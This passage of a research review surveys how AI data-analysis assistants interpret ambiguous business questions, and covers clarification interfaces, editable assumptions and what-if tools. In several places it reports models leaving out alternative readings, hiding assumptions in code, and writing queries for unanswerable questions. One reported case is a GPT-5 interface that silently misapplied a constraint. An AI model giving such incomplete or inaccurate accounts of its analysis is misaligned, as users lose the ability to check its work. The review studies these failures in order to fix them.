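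3. An independent agent rejects options that measure something else, don't suit the study's design or duplicate another option. It also fixes the test of significance before anyone has seen a result.
4. A further agent writes a program that runs the combinations of the most important valid options, usually 100 to 250 of them.
5. A reviewing agent checks the program, and serious errors must be fixed before anyone reads the results.
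6. The last agents compare the decisive choices with what the paper's authors wrote about them, and assemble a report.

The report gives the share of analyses that agree with the published direction, the share that are also significant, and how much each analytical choice changes that second share. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative definition. Across ten management papers, the direction mostly held, but the results were often not significant. The median cost was $56 per paper.

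The result still depends on which model lists the analysis options. When a model from another company repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For three of the other four, the difference was in which significance test to use. For the fourth, the conclusion held in 46% of the second model's analyses, compared with 10% of the first's, because the second model never included an adjustment for an existing trend.

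### Finding choices that fixed lists miss

People who study analytic choices usually sort them into categories set in advance or drawn up by hand afterwards, and may overlook a choice that fits none of them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead identifies choices from the finished analyses. A language model marks the lines of code that carry out each decision and links them to any sentence in the written report that mentions it. It then merges decisions that do the same thing under different names, and groups options into a fork if a competent analyst could not use them together in the same script. For example, an analyst can either drop players with no skin-tone rating or fill in the missing ratings, so those options belong to the same fork. An analyst who drops the players can also use logistic regression, so that choice belongs to a different fork.

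The team applied this to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' football analyses and 19 by human teams, and found 317 forks, most of them rare. Only 17 counted as "pivotal", which required that at least a quarter of the analyses reached the fork and that their choices were sufficiently split. The team measured the split by the effective number of options, 1 / Σp², where p is each option's share, and set the threshold at 1.5. An even split between two options gives 2. If 90% of the analyses choose the same option, the effective number is about 1.2, so the fork isn't pivotal even if every analysis reaches it.

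Of the most common decision points, 60% were missing from the list that Bertran and colleagues had used, including some that more than half of the analyses reached. About 7 to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. An assistant should therefore compile its display of assumptions from the code, because a display based on its own summary would leave out the choices that the user has no other way of discovering.

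The exact counts are uncertain. Grouping the same input repeatedly produced between 281 and 317 forks, although the common ones were stable. The rate of unreported decisions roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested the tool with users.

### Alternatives from a model are not neutral

If an assistant generated three more analyses to show beside the first, the model it used would affect how much they differed. In Gao and Xiao's trading data, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of 150 Claude agents. Someone who asked Codex five times would probably get five analyses showing a fall in volume and might take their agreement as strong confirmation. Even a large set of analyses can omit a common method. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams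 had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may have contributed to this.

The share of AI runs that reach a particular answer is therefore a poor guide to how likely that answer is to be right. A designer can reduce the bias by drawing options from several companies' models, keeping the user's favoured conclusion out of the instructions, and deciding which options are valid before calculating anything. Logging discarded analyses would make selective reporting easier to spot.

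Balaji and colleagues' viewer shows which forks account for variation in the results but hides which way each option moves them, so that reviewers can't pick options to get the conclusion they want. That makes sense for judging research methods, but a manager deciding how much stock to order needs to know that one way of booking returns turns a rise in net sales into a fall. Experiments with users are needed to find out how people respond when they see several results.

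### What carries over to business questions

These studies show that competent analyses can conflict, but their rates of disagreement don't apply to ordinary business questions. Miao and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which researchers had already disagreed. Many of the scientific effects are also close to zero, so a small change in method can reverse their sign. The scientific evidence is more relevant to a question like "Did the discount increase sales?", which may need both covariates and regression, than to "Did revenue fall?", which needs neither.

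Written definitions should also reduce the spread. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team that had analysed the football data, the estimates clustered around that team's original result. But their main experiment specified in advance which quantity to estimate, and a typical business question doesn't. The Thumbtack assistant often changed its table or interpretation, which suggests that such questions leave plenty of room for disagreement.

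*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) describes the experiment closest to routine reporting. Six models processed government appointment records from a Canadian province, a task like those of a junior analyst. They had to combine files, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate rates for each department and year, and fit a simple regression. There were 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompting style and temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Results differed between attempts with identical settings, even at a temperature of zero. Many of the reappointment rates matched a human analyst's, and those that didn't were nearly always lower. Most regressions showed no significant trend, like the human analyst's, though a few could have led to the opposite conclusion.

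The differences came mainly from preparing the data. Some models left out files or read years differently. The way a program sorted tied records could change which appointment counted as a person's first. Models also differed in whether they kept records that named no organisation. Cui and Alexander tested only one task on one dataset, and they don't call every departure from the human analysis an error. Leaving out a file is hard to defend, so an assistant should correct that before it answers. How to treat incomplete records may be a matter of judgement, so the assistant should tell the user what it did if that changes the result.

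## Prototype studies: letting users choose what their question means

When a question leaves open a choice that affects the answer, an assistant can ask the user first, or it can answer and show what it assumed. Designers have built prototypes of both kinds, some of them long before large language models. Human experts often have to ask too. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) cites a collection of 2,459 conversations in which people asked SQL experts for data, and 31.9% included a request that needed clarifying. Of the 27 ambiguous requests that Palani and Setlur collected from professional analysts, 19 left open which field or concept in the data a word referred to, which users can often settle by choosing from a short menu.

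### Menus and sliders beside the chart

DataTone (Gao, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2015) was a research system that turned typed questions into charts and let users change how it had interpreted them. In one example, the user types "show me medals for hockey and skating by country" to query a table of Olympic athletes. The system looks for close matches between the words and phrases in the question and the table's column names and values. "Hockey" could mean ice hockey or field hockey, "skating" could mean any of three sports, and "medals" could mean the total or a breakdown into gold, silver and bronze. DataTone ranks the combinations, charts the best one, and puts three menus under the question with the other options. When the user picks an option, choices that no longer fit disappear from the other menus.

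DataTone also remembers earlier choices. It ranks each option by

score = default score + 0.5 × (sum of recency weights for past uses)

so a recent choice counts for more than an old one. Once the user has picked ice hockey, "hockey" will tend to mean ice hockey in later questions. But the system also treats a menu that the user left alone as weak agreement with the default. If the user never noticed the menu, an unexamined assumption gets stronger with every question.

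Sixteen people tried DataTone and IBM's Watson Analytics, which responded to a typed question with a list of similar questions it could answer. To keep participants from copying the wording of the task, Gao and colleagues gave them facts, such as "North Dakota has the fewest number of people without jobs", and asked for a chart showing each one. In ten minutes, people completed 5.43 facts correctly on average with DataTone and 2.00 with Watson. Fourteen participants preferred DataTone, and all but one used its menus.

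The two products differed in so many ways that the menus may explain only part of the gap. Participants could also spot a wrong interpretation easily because they already knew what the chart should show, whereas a manager who asks whether revenue fell has no known answer to check against.

Words such as "large" and "near" have a range of possible meanings rather than a short list, so *Eviza* (Setlur, Battersby and colleagues, 2016) lets users adjust them with sliders. If the user asks for "large earthquakes near California", Eviza shows earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more within 100 miles of the state, with one slider for magnitude and another for distance. Setlur and colleagues argue against having the system question the user until the request is fully specified, because the user then has to go through several exchanges before seeing any data.

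Twelve volunteers from a software company did five tasks with Eviza and the same five with Tableau's ordinary point-and-click software. The tasks took 167 seconds on average with Eviza and 381 with Tableau. This compares typing with clicking and doesn't isolate the effect of the sliders, so the participants' behavior and comments are more useful here. Eight of the 12 typed something vague enough to need interpretation. At least two overlooked the sliders at first because they were below the chart. One participant asked for "recent" earthquakes and expected to set a range of dates, but got a slider for the number of most recent earthquakes. The slider could change that number but couldn't switch the interpretation to dates. Another participant said, "I'm actually more irritated by the assumptions the machine makes", and would rather have spelled out the request.

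### How a language model finds the readings

DataTone and Eviza relied on word lists and hand-written rules. Current systems can get candidate readings from a language model instead. PleaSQLarify does this by sampling:

1. GPT-4o writes a query for the same question 50 times, with enough randomness to produce different versions.
2. The system runs the queries on a test database and groups those with similar results. Two queries with different code but the same output count as the same reading.
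3. It breaks each query into clauses and finds the ones that are typical of a group. A clause that appears in 90% of a group's queries but only 30% of all queries has a "lift" of 3, so it is a good marker for that group.
4. It ranks the clauses, or sets of clauses, by how much the user's answer would narrow down the readings, and asks about the best one.
5. The user answers yes or no, the system drops the queries that don't fit, and the process repeats from the second step.

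Grouping by output keeps the system from asking about differences that only a programmer would care about. In simulations with an ideal user, the system needed between two and eight answers to find the right query.

### Choosing the most informative question

The ranking in step four uses expected information gain, a measure of how much uncertainty a question will remove on average. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, use the same measure. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about which reading the user meant:

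H(Y) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of reading i, and the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected gain from a question X is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

IG(X) = H(Y) − Σ P(x) H(Y | X = x)

Suppose the retailer's assistant considers four readings of "Did revenue fall in the third quarter?"

- Gross sales, compared with the second quarter: 0.4
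- Net sales, compared with the second quarter: 0.3
- Net sales, compared with last year: 0.2
- Gross sales, compared with last year: 0.1

The entropy is 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.85 bits. If the assistant asks "Gross or net?", each answer has a probability of 0.5. "Gross" leaves two readings with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 (0.72 bits), and "net" leaves two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 (0.97 bits). The average remaining entropy is 0.85 bits, so the question removes 1 bit of uncertainty.

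The assistant could also ask, "Do you mean gross sales compared with last year?" There is a 10% chance that the user says yes, which settles which reading is correct. The other 90% of the time, three readings remain, with an entropy of 1.53 bits. The expected information gain is 1.85 − 0.9 × 1.53, or about 0.47 bits.

There is a quicker way to get these numbers. The information that an answer gives about the reading equals the information that the reading gives about the answer:

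H(Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

A user with a particular reading in mind can give only one answer, so H(X | Y) is zero and the information gain equals the entropy of the answers. A yes-or-no question therefore yields at most 1 bit, and it yields more the closer the two answers are to equally likely.

| Question | Split | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross or net? | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 |
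| Do you mean gross sales against the second quarter? | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Second quarter or last year? | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Do you mean gross sales against last year? | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.47 |

This strategy optimizes only the next question, although Qiu and colleagues call it globally optimal. Starting with "Gross or net?" always takes two questions to reach a single reading. Naming the readings one at a time, most likely first, takes an average of 1.9 questions (one 40% of the time, two 30% and three 30%). The difference is tiny here, and "Gross or net?" is probably easier to answer.

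Qiu and colleagues tested the measure on 290 database questions for which the model gave its best query a probability below 0.7, and simulated the user's replies. The final query returned the right result in 76.6% of cases when the system chose what to ask by expected gain, 73.4% when it ignored the probabilities of the options, and 72.1% when it started with the most probable option. These improvements are modest, and the simulated users never misunderstood a question.

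The calculation also depends on the model's probabilities, which may not match what people in the company mean. In *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that can ask clarifying questions, models tended to choose the same default reading when they answered without asking, and they asked less often when that default was strong. If a model gives "gross sales against the second quarter" a probability of 0.95 because most of its training examples work that way, the expected gain from asking will be small, even at a company where everyone uses net sales.

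Entropy also doesn't measure whether the choice matters, since two equally likely readings can give the same figure. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) therefore runs the candidate queries and asks the user about a choice only when two queries that differ in that choice alone return different answers. But readings that give the same answer today may give different answers after someone corrects a record. On a set of deliberately ambiguous questions, swapping values in the data made the two reference queries return different answers in 424 of 1,206 eligible cases. A manager who wants the same report every month may therefore have to settle a choice even when it doesn't affect this month's figures.

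### What users did with PleaSQLarify

Chan and colleagues watched 12 computer science graduate students and professionals, all of whom knew some SQL, use PleaSQLarify. Each worked through up to five ambiguous questions about a small film database. For each question, participants said how they understood it, explained how the groups of queries differed, and then narrowed the queries down to the one they wanted. They completed 84.4% of the subtasks, counting partial solutions.

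Four of the 12 participants said they had not realised that a question was ambiguous until the interface showed them other readings. One was working on a request for films "lasting two hours" and began to wonder whether it meant exactly two hours or longer. Five participants found a query they liked better than the one they had set out to get, though some of these queries differed only slightly, such as by adding a column for the film's title or sorting the rows.

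However, seven participants couldn't find their reading in at least one task and settled on another when the researchers prompted them to consider alternatives. Some may have learned something about their question, while others may have just accepted one of the available options. PleaSQLarify draws all its options from the first 50 queries, so a reading that the model missed at the start can't appear later. One participant felt they were "validating more, rather than being in control".

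Participants rated the system 5.92 out of 7 for helping them recognise and explore several interpretations, compared with ordinary use of a language model. They made this comparison from memory, because the study had no second system. Answering the questions also required reading SQL clauses, which most managers can't do.

### Multiple-choice questions in plain language

*AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba that asks its questions in words. The system gives a language model a list of ambiguity types with definitions and examples, and the model marks the phrases in the user's question that fit a type. Some types concern the database, such as which column or stored value a word refers to, or whether the user wants to sort, group or filter. The rest concern knowledge from outside the database, including vague dates and questions with a false premise.

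For example, when someone asks how many racing drivers "born after the end of the Vietnam War have been ranked 2", AmbiSQL offers two dates for the end of the war, 29 March 1973 and 30 April 1975, and asks which column holds the ranking. With each clarifying question, users can also choose "Abstain" to skip it if it is irrelevant, or "Others" to type an answer that isn't on the list, which PleaSQLarify's users could not do. The system saves the answers as preferences, checks the clarified question for new ambiguities, and then passes it to the program that writes the SQL.

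AmbiSQL can show its new query next to the one it would have written without clarification, so users can see what their answers changed. Ding and colleagues present it as a demonstration with 40 sample questions and report no user study, so how people respond to its questions is unknown.

### Choosing from a panel or talking it through

*ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of asking users what they mean. In conversational disambiguation, the assistant asks questions in a chat and the user types replies. In structured disambiguation, a panel lists every ambiguous phrase with its possible meanings, and provides a slider where the meaning is a number. The user can select an option and see the resulting query and table, compare it with another option, or reject the supposed ambiguity. The panel is based on the idea that recognising the right meaning is easier than putting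 it into words.

Splitting the question into phrases also keeps the list short. One benchmark question is "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995." Revenue can be before or after discounts and can include or exclude returned items, "nation" can be the customer's or the supplier's, and the year can be based on any of four dates. Writing out every combination would take 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 sentences, but the panel can cover them with four short questions.

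Hu and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated user on 311 tasks built from 101 ambiguous questions. With o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the methods were about equally accurate, with 43.7% of final queries correct after a conversation and 42.4% after using the panel. The panel took about half the effort (18 points versus 34), measured as the amount of text the simulated user wrote plus a tenth of the amount it read. A third method, which listed complete interpretations of the question as full sentences, led to correct queries only 28.9% of the time.

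Finding the ambiguities was the hardest part. GPT-6 Sol wrote the right query in 74.6% of tasks when Hu and colleagues supplied the correct meaning of each phrase, but in only 51.8% when it had to find the ambiguous phrases and ask about them. It found every ambiguity and all its possible meanings in 40.8% of tasks. No model produced a list with nothing missing and nothing extra in more than 14% of tasks. Some models treated "year" as an open-ended question even though the database covered only 2022 and 2023. A panel can therefore look complete but leave out a choice that affects the answer.

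The human study was small, with eight participants who regularly analyse data. Each asked three questions with each of the two interfaces, in balanced order. For each interface, two questions came from the benchmark and participants made up the third. They rated both interfaces from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Conversation | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| Effort | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| Frustration | 2.88 | 2.00 |
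| Confidence in the result | 5.25 | 5.38 |
| Clarity about how the system read the question | 5.13 | 5.75 |

All the differences favour the panel, but with only eight participants they could easily be due to chance. Participants also singled out the preview tables as helpful, so some of the benefit may come from seeing results rather than having a list of options. Hu and colleagues report only ratings and comments from this study, so it is unclear whether the panel helped people get the right answer or made them more critical than a plain answer would have.

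### Asking first or showing the assumption

Commercial assistants mostly give one answer. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports that Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions that its classifier marks as ambiguous. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification when the company's own instructions tell it to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent also relies on such instructions to handle ambiguity. When these products do answer, they choose one interpretation of the question and state it.

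Language models are less reliable about stating how they interpreted a request. Xu, Lin and Ma gave four recent models 204 requests that didn't fully specify a calculation, and told them to state their assumptions and provide queries for other interpretations. One request was for "average rental price per day". If two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six, the average of their daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average rental period is $1.50. All four models used the first method, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also provided the second.

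Across the tests, the models mentioned the choice in only 38 to 70% of cases. They returned both readings in only 15 to 58% of the cases where they could compute both. When a model left out a reading, it could usually compute it when asked directly. A stronger model might therefore leave out readings just as often, because the problem lies mainly in what models report. Xu, Lin and Ma got better results with a system that first decides whether the request leaves a choice open and then computes each reading separately. The share of open requests for which it returned every reading was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than for a system that gives a single answer. In a simulated conversation, it also needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question.

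Telling a model to ask more questions has drawbacks, which Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* using simulated users and GPT-5.4. On ambiguous database questions, the model made 0.89 wrong assumptions per conversation without special instructions. Telling it to ask about ambiguities cut this to 0.34, but it repeated itself about once per conversation, and the average conversation grew from 1.84 to 3.33 turns. The share of questions handled without a wrong assumption or a needless question fell from 36% to 17%. For chart requests, the same instruction raised that share from 20% to 30%. A prompt based on the mistakes in 600 earlier conversations did best on both, with 45% for database questions and 32% for chart requests.

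In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents left to decide for themselves often stopped asking questions while ambiguities remained. When an agent had to ask ten questions, about five concerned a real ambiguity, three were unimportant, and the user couldn't answer the other two. Asking can also make an assistant more likely to answer when it shouldn't. In *ABISS*, some questions had no answer in the database. After asking the simulated user about such a question without success, models still wrote a query in 51% of conversations, compared with 24% when they had to respond to the same questions immediately.

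Answering first looks better on these numbers, but they probably overstate its advantage. Dutta and colleagues' simulated user corrects every wrong assumption, so a bad default adds only one extra turn. Real users may not notice the default, as happened with Eviza's sliders, and a bad one could then lead to a wrong decision. Anchoring is another reason to ask first, and a manager who sees the results before choosing could also pick the interpretation with the most welcome number. None of the user studies of DataTone, Eviza, PleaSQLarify or ARCS tested for this.

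When a question has two or three readings that take little computation, showing them together with clear labels is probably the best compromise. The user loses no time and doesn't have to notice a menu. Asking first makes more sense when there are many combinations, when a query takes a lot of time or computation, or when the user would be tempted to pick the reading whose result they prefer. In the last case, the assistant should ask without previewing the results.

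Some choices should not be raised with users every time. Xu, Lin and Ma leave open whether a query for the top product should return one row or all the tied ones. Hu and colleagues treat ties and rounding as conventions to set once for everyone, because otherwise almost every question would be ambiguous. That seems sensible for a company, as long as users can look up the conventions.

### Choosing a reading and testing an explanation

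The user studies mostly show that people can reach the query they wanted, or that they notice a reading they had not expected. Noticing is useful because someone who doesn't know that "revenue" has two meanings can't ask about the other one. But participants had to produce a chart, a table or a query, not explain why a figure had changed. Chan and colleagues say that their setup assumes a user with a well-formed intent and doesn't cover people who are unsure what they want or change their minds.

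The last task in the DataTone study came closest to open-ended analysis. Participants played a salesperson in Alberta, Canada, who wanted a bigger advertising budget, and used the data to build a case for their boss. They made one to three charts, which highlighted Alberta as a high-performing region. Participants were told to make a one-sided argument, so their charts don't show that menus discourage people from considering other explanations. But the menus could only offer other meanings of the words participants typed. A better test would be to ask participants whether advertising explains Alberta's sales, and record which other explanations they check.

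## Prototype studies: editable assumptions and interactive exploration

After interpreting a question, the assistant still has to make analytic choices, such as how to treat missing values. Some prototypes list these choices as text that the user can edit. Others let the user change an input, a filter or a statistical model and watch the result change. A manager could use either kind to find out why returns dropped, or just to keep changing the choices until the result looks right.

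### Stepwise and Phasewise

For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues first observed how 15 people who regularly analyse data used ChatGPT with a plugin that ran its code. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 106 steered the AI towards a different method or output, including 36 that corrected an assumption, and another 57 helped to check the results. Participants often had to work out the AI's assumptions from its code, and the average reply contained 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation. As wrong assumptions accumulated over a long conversation, some participants asked for an undo button.

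The team then built two prototypes that show the assumptions separately from the code.

- **Stepwise** splits the task into small subgoals. For each one, it lists a few assumptions, each paired with an action. With the retailer's data, a pair might read "an empty returns field means no return" and "replace with zero". The user can edit, add or delete these before the system writes and runs the code for that subgoal and proposes the next one.
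- **Phasewise** handles the whole task in three phases. It first lists the relevant columns with its assumptions about each, and its assumptions about the output. It then writes a plan in plain language, including optional steps that the user can tick, and finally the code. The user can edit all three.

Both prototypes also have a side panel where the user can ask about a piece of code or run a separate query without disturbing the main analysis.

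### More control, but no clear drop in missed errors

Eighteen people proficient in Python used Stepwise, Phasewise and a chat system for two tasks each. The chat system also listed its assumptions, but people could change them only by sending another message. The comparison therefore tests the combined effect of editing assumptions directly, the side panel and the new layout, not the effect of seeing assumptions.

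Kazemitabaar and colleagues chose tasks that the AI got wrong in all ten trial runs on each system. One task asked for the most popular Korean dramas with only one genre, and the AI did not filter out dramas whose genre was "Unknown" or handle extreme vote counts. Participants knew their job was to find the mistakes. When they said they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and gave a hint if an error remained.

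| Measure | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not completed (of 36) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time on completed tasks (seconds) | 543 | 658 | 588 |

In 31 of the 108 tasks, participants said they had finished while an error remained. The differences in hints and time were not statistically significant, and too few tasks went uncompleted for a comparison. The difference in hints was in the hoped-for direction, however, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement.

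The questionnaire results were clearer. Participants felt more in control with both prototypes than with the chat, and found it easier to fix the AI's mistakes and verify its answers. But they did not feel more successful, and they felt more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with the chat. Although checking felt easier, there is no good evidence that people caught more errors.

One reason may be that the list contains only the assumptions the model wrote down, so users can't edit any it left out. In another task, the AI missed several sub-brands of Nivea. One participant corrected the assumption after finding the "Unknown" genre in the summary statistics that Phasewise shows for each column, so seeing the data may have helped more than seeing the list.

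Editing may still change how people treat the assumptions they do see. One participant said that when they could not edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But another felt less need to validate the result in Stepwise because they had already inspected each step. Validating the result less is risky if an error only becomes visible when the steps are combined.

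The model also failed to apply some edits, and changing an early assumption erased later edits, so some participants avoided making changes. A failed edit could do more harm than a list of assumptions that users can't edit, because making the edit gives the user a reason to trust the result.

Participants mostly repaired the analysis rather than testing alternatives. Each task had an expected solution, so the study could not show whether people would compare two defensible analyses. Participants came closest to testing alternatives in their 82 side queries, 62 of which they ran to understand the data and its limitations. For example, one person plotted a column's distribution before choosing a cut-off for outliers. Testing an alternative would have meant trying a second cut-off to see whether the answer changed.

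Many participants wanted to see a result before they edited anything. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that assistants could try the whole task first and then give users many chances to intervene. This would save time, but people could anchor on the first number they see.

### Warnings that people act on

Warnings can direct users to the assumptions most worth checking. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a data-science agent, summarises its work at five levels of detail and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. Users can ask the system to verify or revise a step. Fifteen people built predictive models, for example to identify customers likely to cancel a subscription. Five had only the agent's raw logs, five had layered summaries with warnings, and five had MUSE.

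Participants succeeded in five of ten tasks with the raw logs and nine of ten with either of the other systems. MUSE's tools for verifying and revising steps didn't improve the success rate over summaries and warnings alone, but participants resolved more warnings with them (2.8 on average, compared with 0.8).

More than half of the warnings (56%) concerned the agent's unverified assumptions about the structure of the data. Yet participants revised only two steps and asked one question in response to warnings about the data or the subject matter, while they requested seven revisions after warnings about method, such as testing a model on only one split of the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that people are more inclined to act on a warning that comes with a practical fix than on one that requires knowledge of the subject.

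These counts are small, and participants worked with public datasets they probably knew little about. A sales manager is more likely to know whether a column called "revenue" includes returned goods. But even the manager may ignore the warning if it includes no instructions.

### Comparing statistical models

A user who can change the statistical model can test an explanation more directly. *Assist, Don't Analyze* (Koonchanok, Kale and Reda, 2025) describes a design that deliberately limits the language model's role. GPT-4 matches the user's request to a list of supported tasks and translates it into a formula or hypothesis test for R, a statistical programming language. R then does all the calculations.

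For example, if the user types that longer flights cost more, the language model writes "price ~ duration", and R fits a model that predicts price from duration. The interface shows the formula and charts of the residuals (actual minus predicted prices). The residuals should look random if the model fits well, and a pattern suggests that something is missing.

Koonchanok and colleagues illustrate this with an invented airline analyst. His first model fits badly, and the chart shows two clusters of tickets, which turn out to be economy and business class. He adds class to the model, and the fit improves. He then asks whether duration affects the price differently in the two classes. In its simplest form, the model for this question is:

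price = a + b × duration + c × business + d × (duration × business)

Here "business" is 1 for a business-class ticket and 0 for an economy ticket. An extra hour adds b to the price in economy and b + d in business class. In the story, duration strongly predicts economy prices, but its effect in business class is weaker and not statistically significant. That alone would not show that the effects differ, because a small or noisy sample can also make an effect non-significant, so the analyst needs to test whether d differs from zero.

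Here the analyst does compare alternative explanations, one based on duration and one based on duration and class, and the residuals give him a reason to prefer the second. But he is a fictional user in a use case, and Koonchanok and colleagues leave user studies to future work. We don't yet know whether real analysts would notice the clusters or ask the same questions.

An earlier tool, *EVM* (2023), offers some evidence on this. It has no language model, so users type the formula for a statistical model themselves, and the tool plots that model's predictions alongside the real data. Twelve working analysts explored one dataset without this feature and another with it, for 25 minutes each. Eight used it at some point to provisionally test a hypothesis, for example by comparing models with and without a certain factor.

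However, they explored more narrowly with the feature. Nearly all had looked briefly at many variables without it and then returned to the interesting ones, whereas most now spent their time on one or two long series of improvements to a model. Two neglected most of the dataset, and two matched the shape of the predictions to the shape of the data without thinking about what the relationships meant. Everyone used the version without the feature first, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the change. Still, a tool that helps people test one explanation thoroughly may leave them less time to think of others.

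### What a slider shows and what it hides

Managers often explore alternatives through what-if analysis, changing the inputs and comparing the predicted outcomes. In *What-if Analysis for Business Users*, Gathani, Liu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 managers in marketing, sales, product development and operations. Many did such analyses on their own in spreadsheets, partly because analysts were scarce and explaining a request to them took time. After trying a prototype, the managers reported deciding faster and with more confidence, though greater confidence is an advantage only if the predictions are good. They also wanted more help judging how far to trust the predictions.

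Suppose the invented retailer's assistant offers a slider for third-quarter returns. Gross sales were 9.6 million, so:

net sales = 9.6 million − returns

With returns at the recorded 0.4 million, net sales are 9.2 million, slightly more than the second quarter's 9.0 million. When the manager moves the slider to 0.6 million, the rise disappears. Counting the goods customers sent back in October brings returns to 0.7 million, which puts net sales below the second quarter's. The manager can now see how much the conclusion depends on the rule for booking returns.

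The same slider also keeps gross sales at 9.6 million whatever happens to returns, an assumption the manager can't see. If the manager uses it to predict the effect of a more generous returns policy, the result will leave out any extra customers the policy attracts. The slider also doesn't show a comparison with last year. The manager could try every position without discovering either limitation, much as the Eviza user could change the number of recent earthquakes but not switch to a range of dates. A label such as "assumes gross sales stay at 9.6 million" would show the assumption, and a second control for gross sales would let the manager test it.

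### When a language model builds the interface

Language models can now write the sliders and the calculations behind them, but they may get the analysis wrong without any visible sign. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, some of the same researchers (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each build interfaces for 150 what-if questions. The researchers compared the results with human-written descriptions of what each question required, including the objective, the constraints and the part of the data to use.

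Depending on the model, between 17.3% and 44.7% of attempts produced no working interface. Among the interfaces that worked, between 35.5% and 81.9% got at least one requirement wrong. In the worst cases, a model misstated or omitted the objective in 77.5% of the questions that had one, and the constraints in 58.2%. The automated judge that scored the interfaces agreed with human scores 90% of the time in a check of 40 interfaces, but was least reliable on objectives. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones would be just as hard for users to notice.

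One question was how much two kinds of online activity had to increase for sales to pass $950,000, considering only weeks with fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions in one division. GPT-5 built an interface with sliders and a heatmap, which presented the target as out of reach because predicted sales peaked at $933,027. The code applied the limit on impressions only when calculating the starting values, and trained the prediction model on all the division's data. It also searched over too coarse a grid. Neither choice was visible on the screen, so a manager would probably have given up on the target.

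Gathani and colleagues instead have the language model first write a specification, which is a short list of named fields such as the outcome, objective, constraints and data to include. A fixed program then turns the specification into an interface, so the same specification always produces the same controls and calculations. For the sales question, this method found increases that reached the target, with predicted sales of $1,253,612.

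A specification lets a reader compare a few named fields with the question instead of searching through code, but it doesn't make the language model better at understanding the question. Only 52.4% of the 1,215 specifications were right at first. After people identified the type of error in each faulty one, the models' repairs raised this to 80.4%. One specification set a score to 0.5 when the question asked to raise it by 0.5, and the resulting slider looked normal. The people who checked the specifications were trained coders, and Gathani and colleagues haven't tested whether managers can do the same.

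Even a correct specification can hide a causal assumption. The interfaces make predictions with models trained on past records, and the benchmark excludes causal analyses. Suppose a shop always advertises most in December. The model will learn that sales are high when advertising is high, so the effect shown by an advertising slider will be partly due to Christmas. Users can compare possible decisions by moving the slider, but this doesn't test whether advertising or Christmas caused the sales. To test that, the shop would have to compare similar weeks with different advertising budgets, or run an experiment.

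### Following several branches

Drilling down means filtering the data to look at a smaller part of it, for example by going from all returns to furniture returns in one region. The system that Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Drill-Down*, describe displays the filters in use as a trail across the screen, so they don't disappear from view as Reddy fears they do in chat. The user can leave one line of investigation, start another and switch between them. The system also suggests up to three further ways to split the data, which it ranks by

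score = new groups of data covered × weight

A suggestion that uses one field has a weight of α × log₂(number of values in the field), where α reflects the language model's estimate of how relevant the field is to the user's aim. If α is 1 for both fields, a product category with eight values has a weight of 3, and a field with two values has a weight of 1.

This favours fields that split the data finely, which may not help to explain a pattern. To find out whether a stricter policy reduced returns, the manager should compare sales before and after the policy changed. A field that marks each sale as before or after the change has only two values, so it would rank low unless the language model judged it especially relevant. The formula doesn't measure whether a split would help to decide between two explanations.

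Twenty students with experience in data analysis used the full system for 20 minutes and a reduced version for another 20. The reduced version had only basic suggestions, no written insights and no tracking of the user's interactions. On average, participants recorded 6.6 insights and explored 4.0 views of the data with the full system, compared with 3.9 insights and 3.0 views with the reduced version. Both versions used the same interface, so the comparison doesn't show whether parallel branches help, although one participant praised being able to switch between them and combine the findings.

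Zheng and colleagues counted an insight only if the participant had confirmed it in a chart and written it down. But the full system supplied ready-made insights to confirm, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean participants thought of more possibilities themselves. In a separate test, 14% of the generated insights contained hallucinations.

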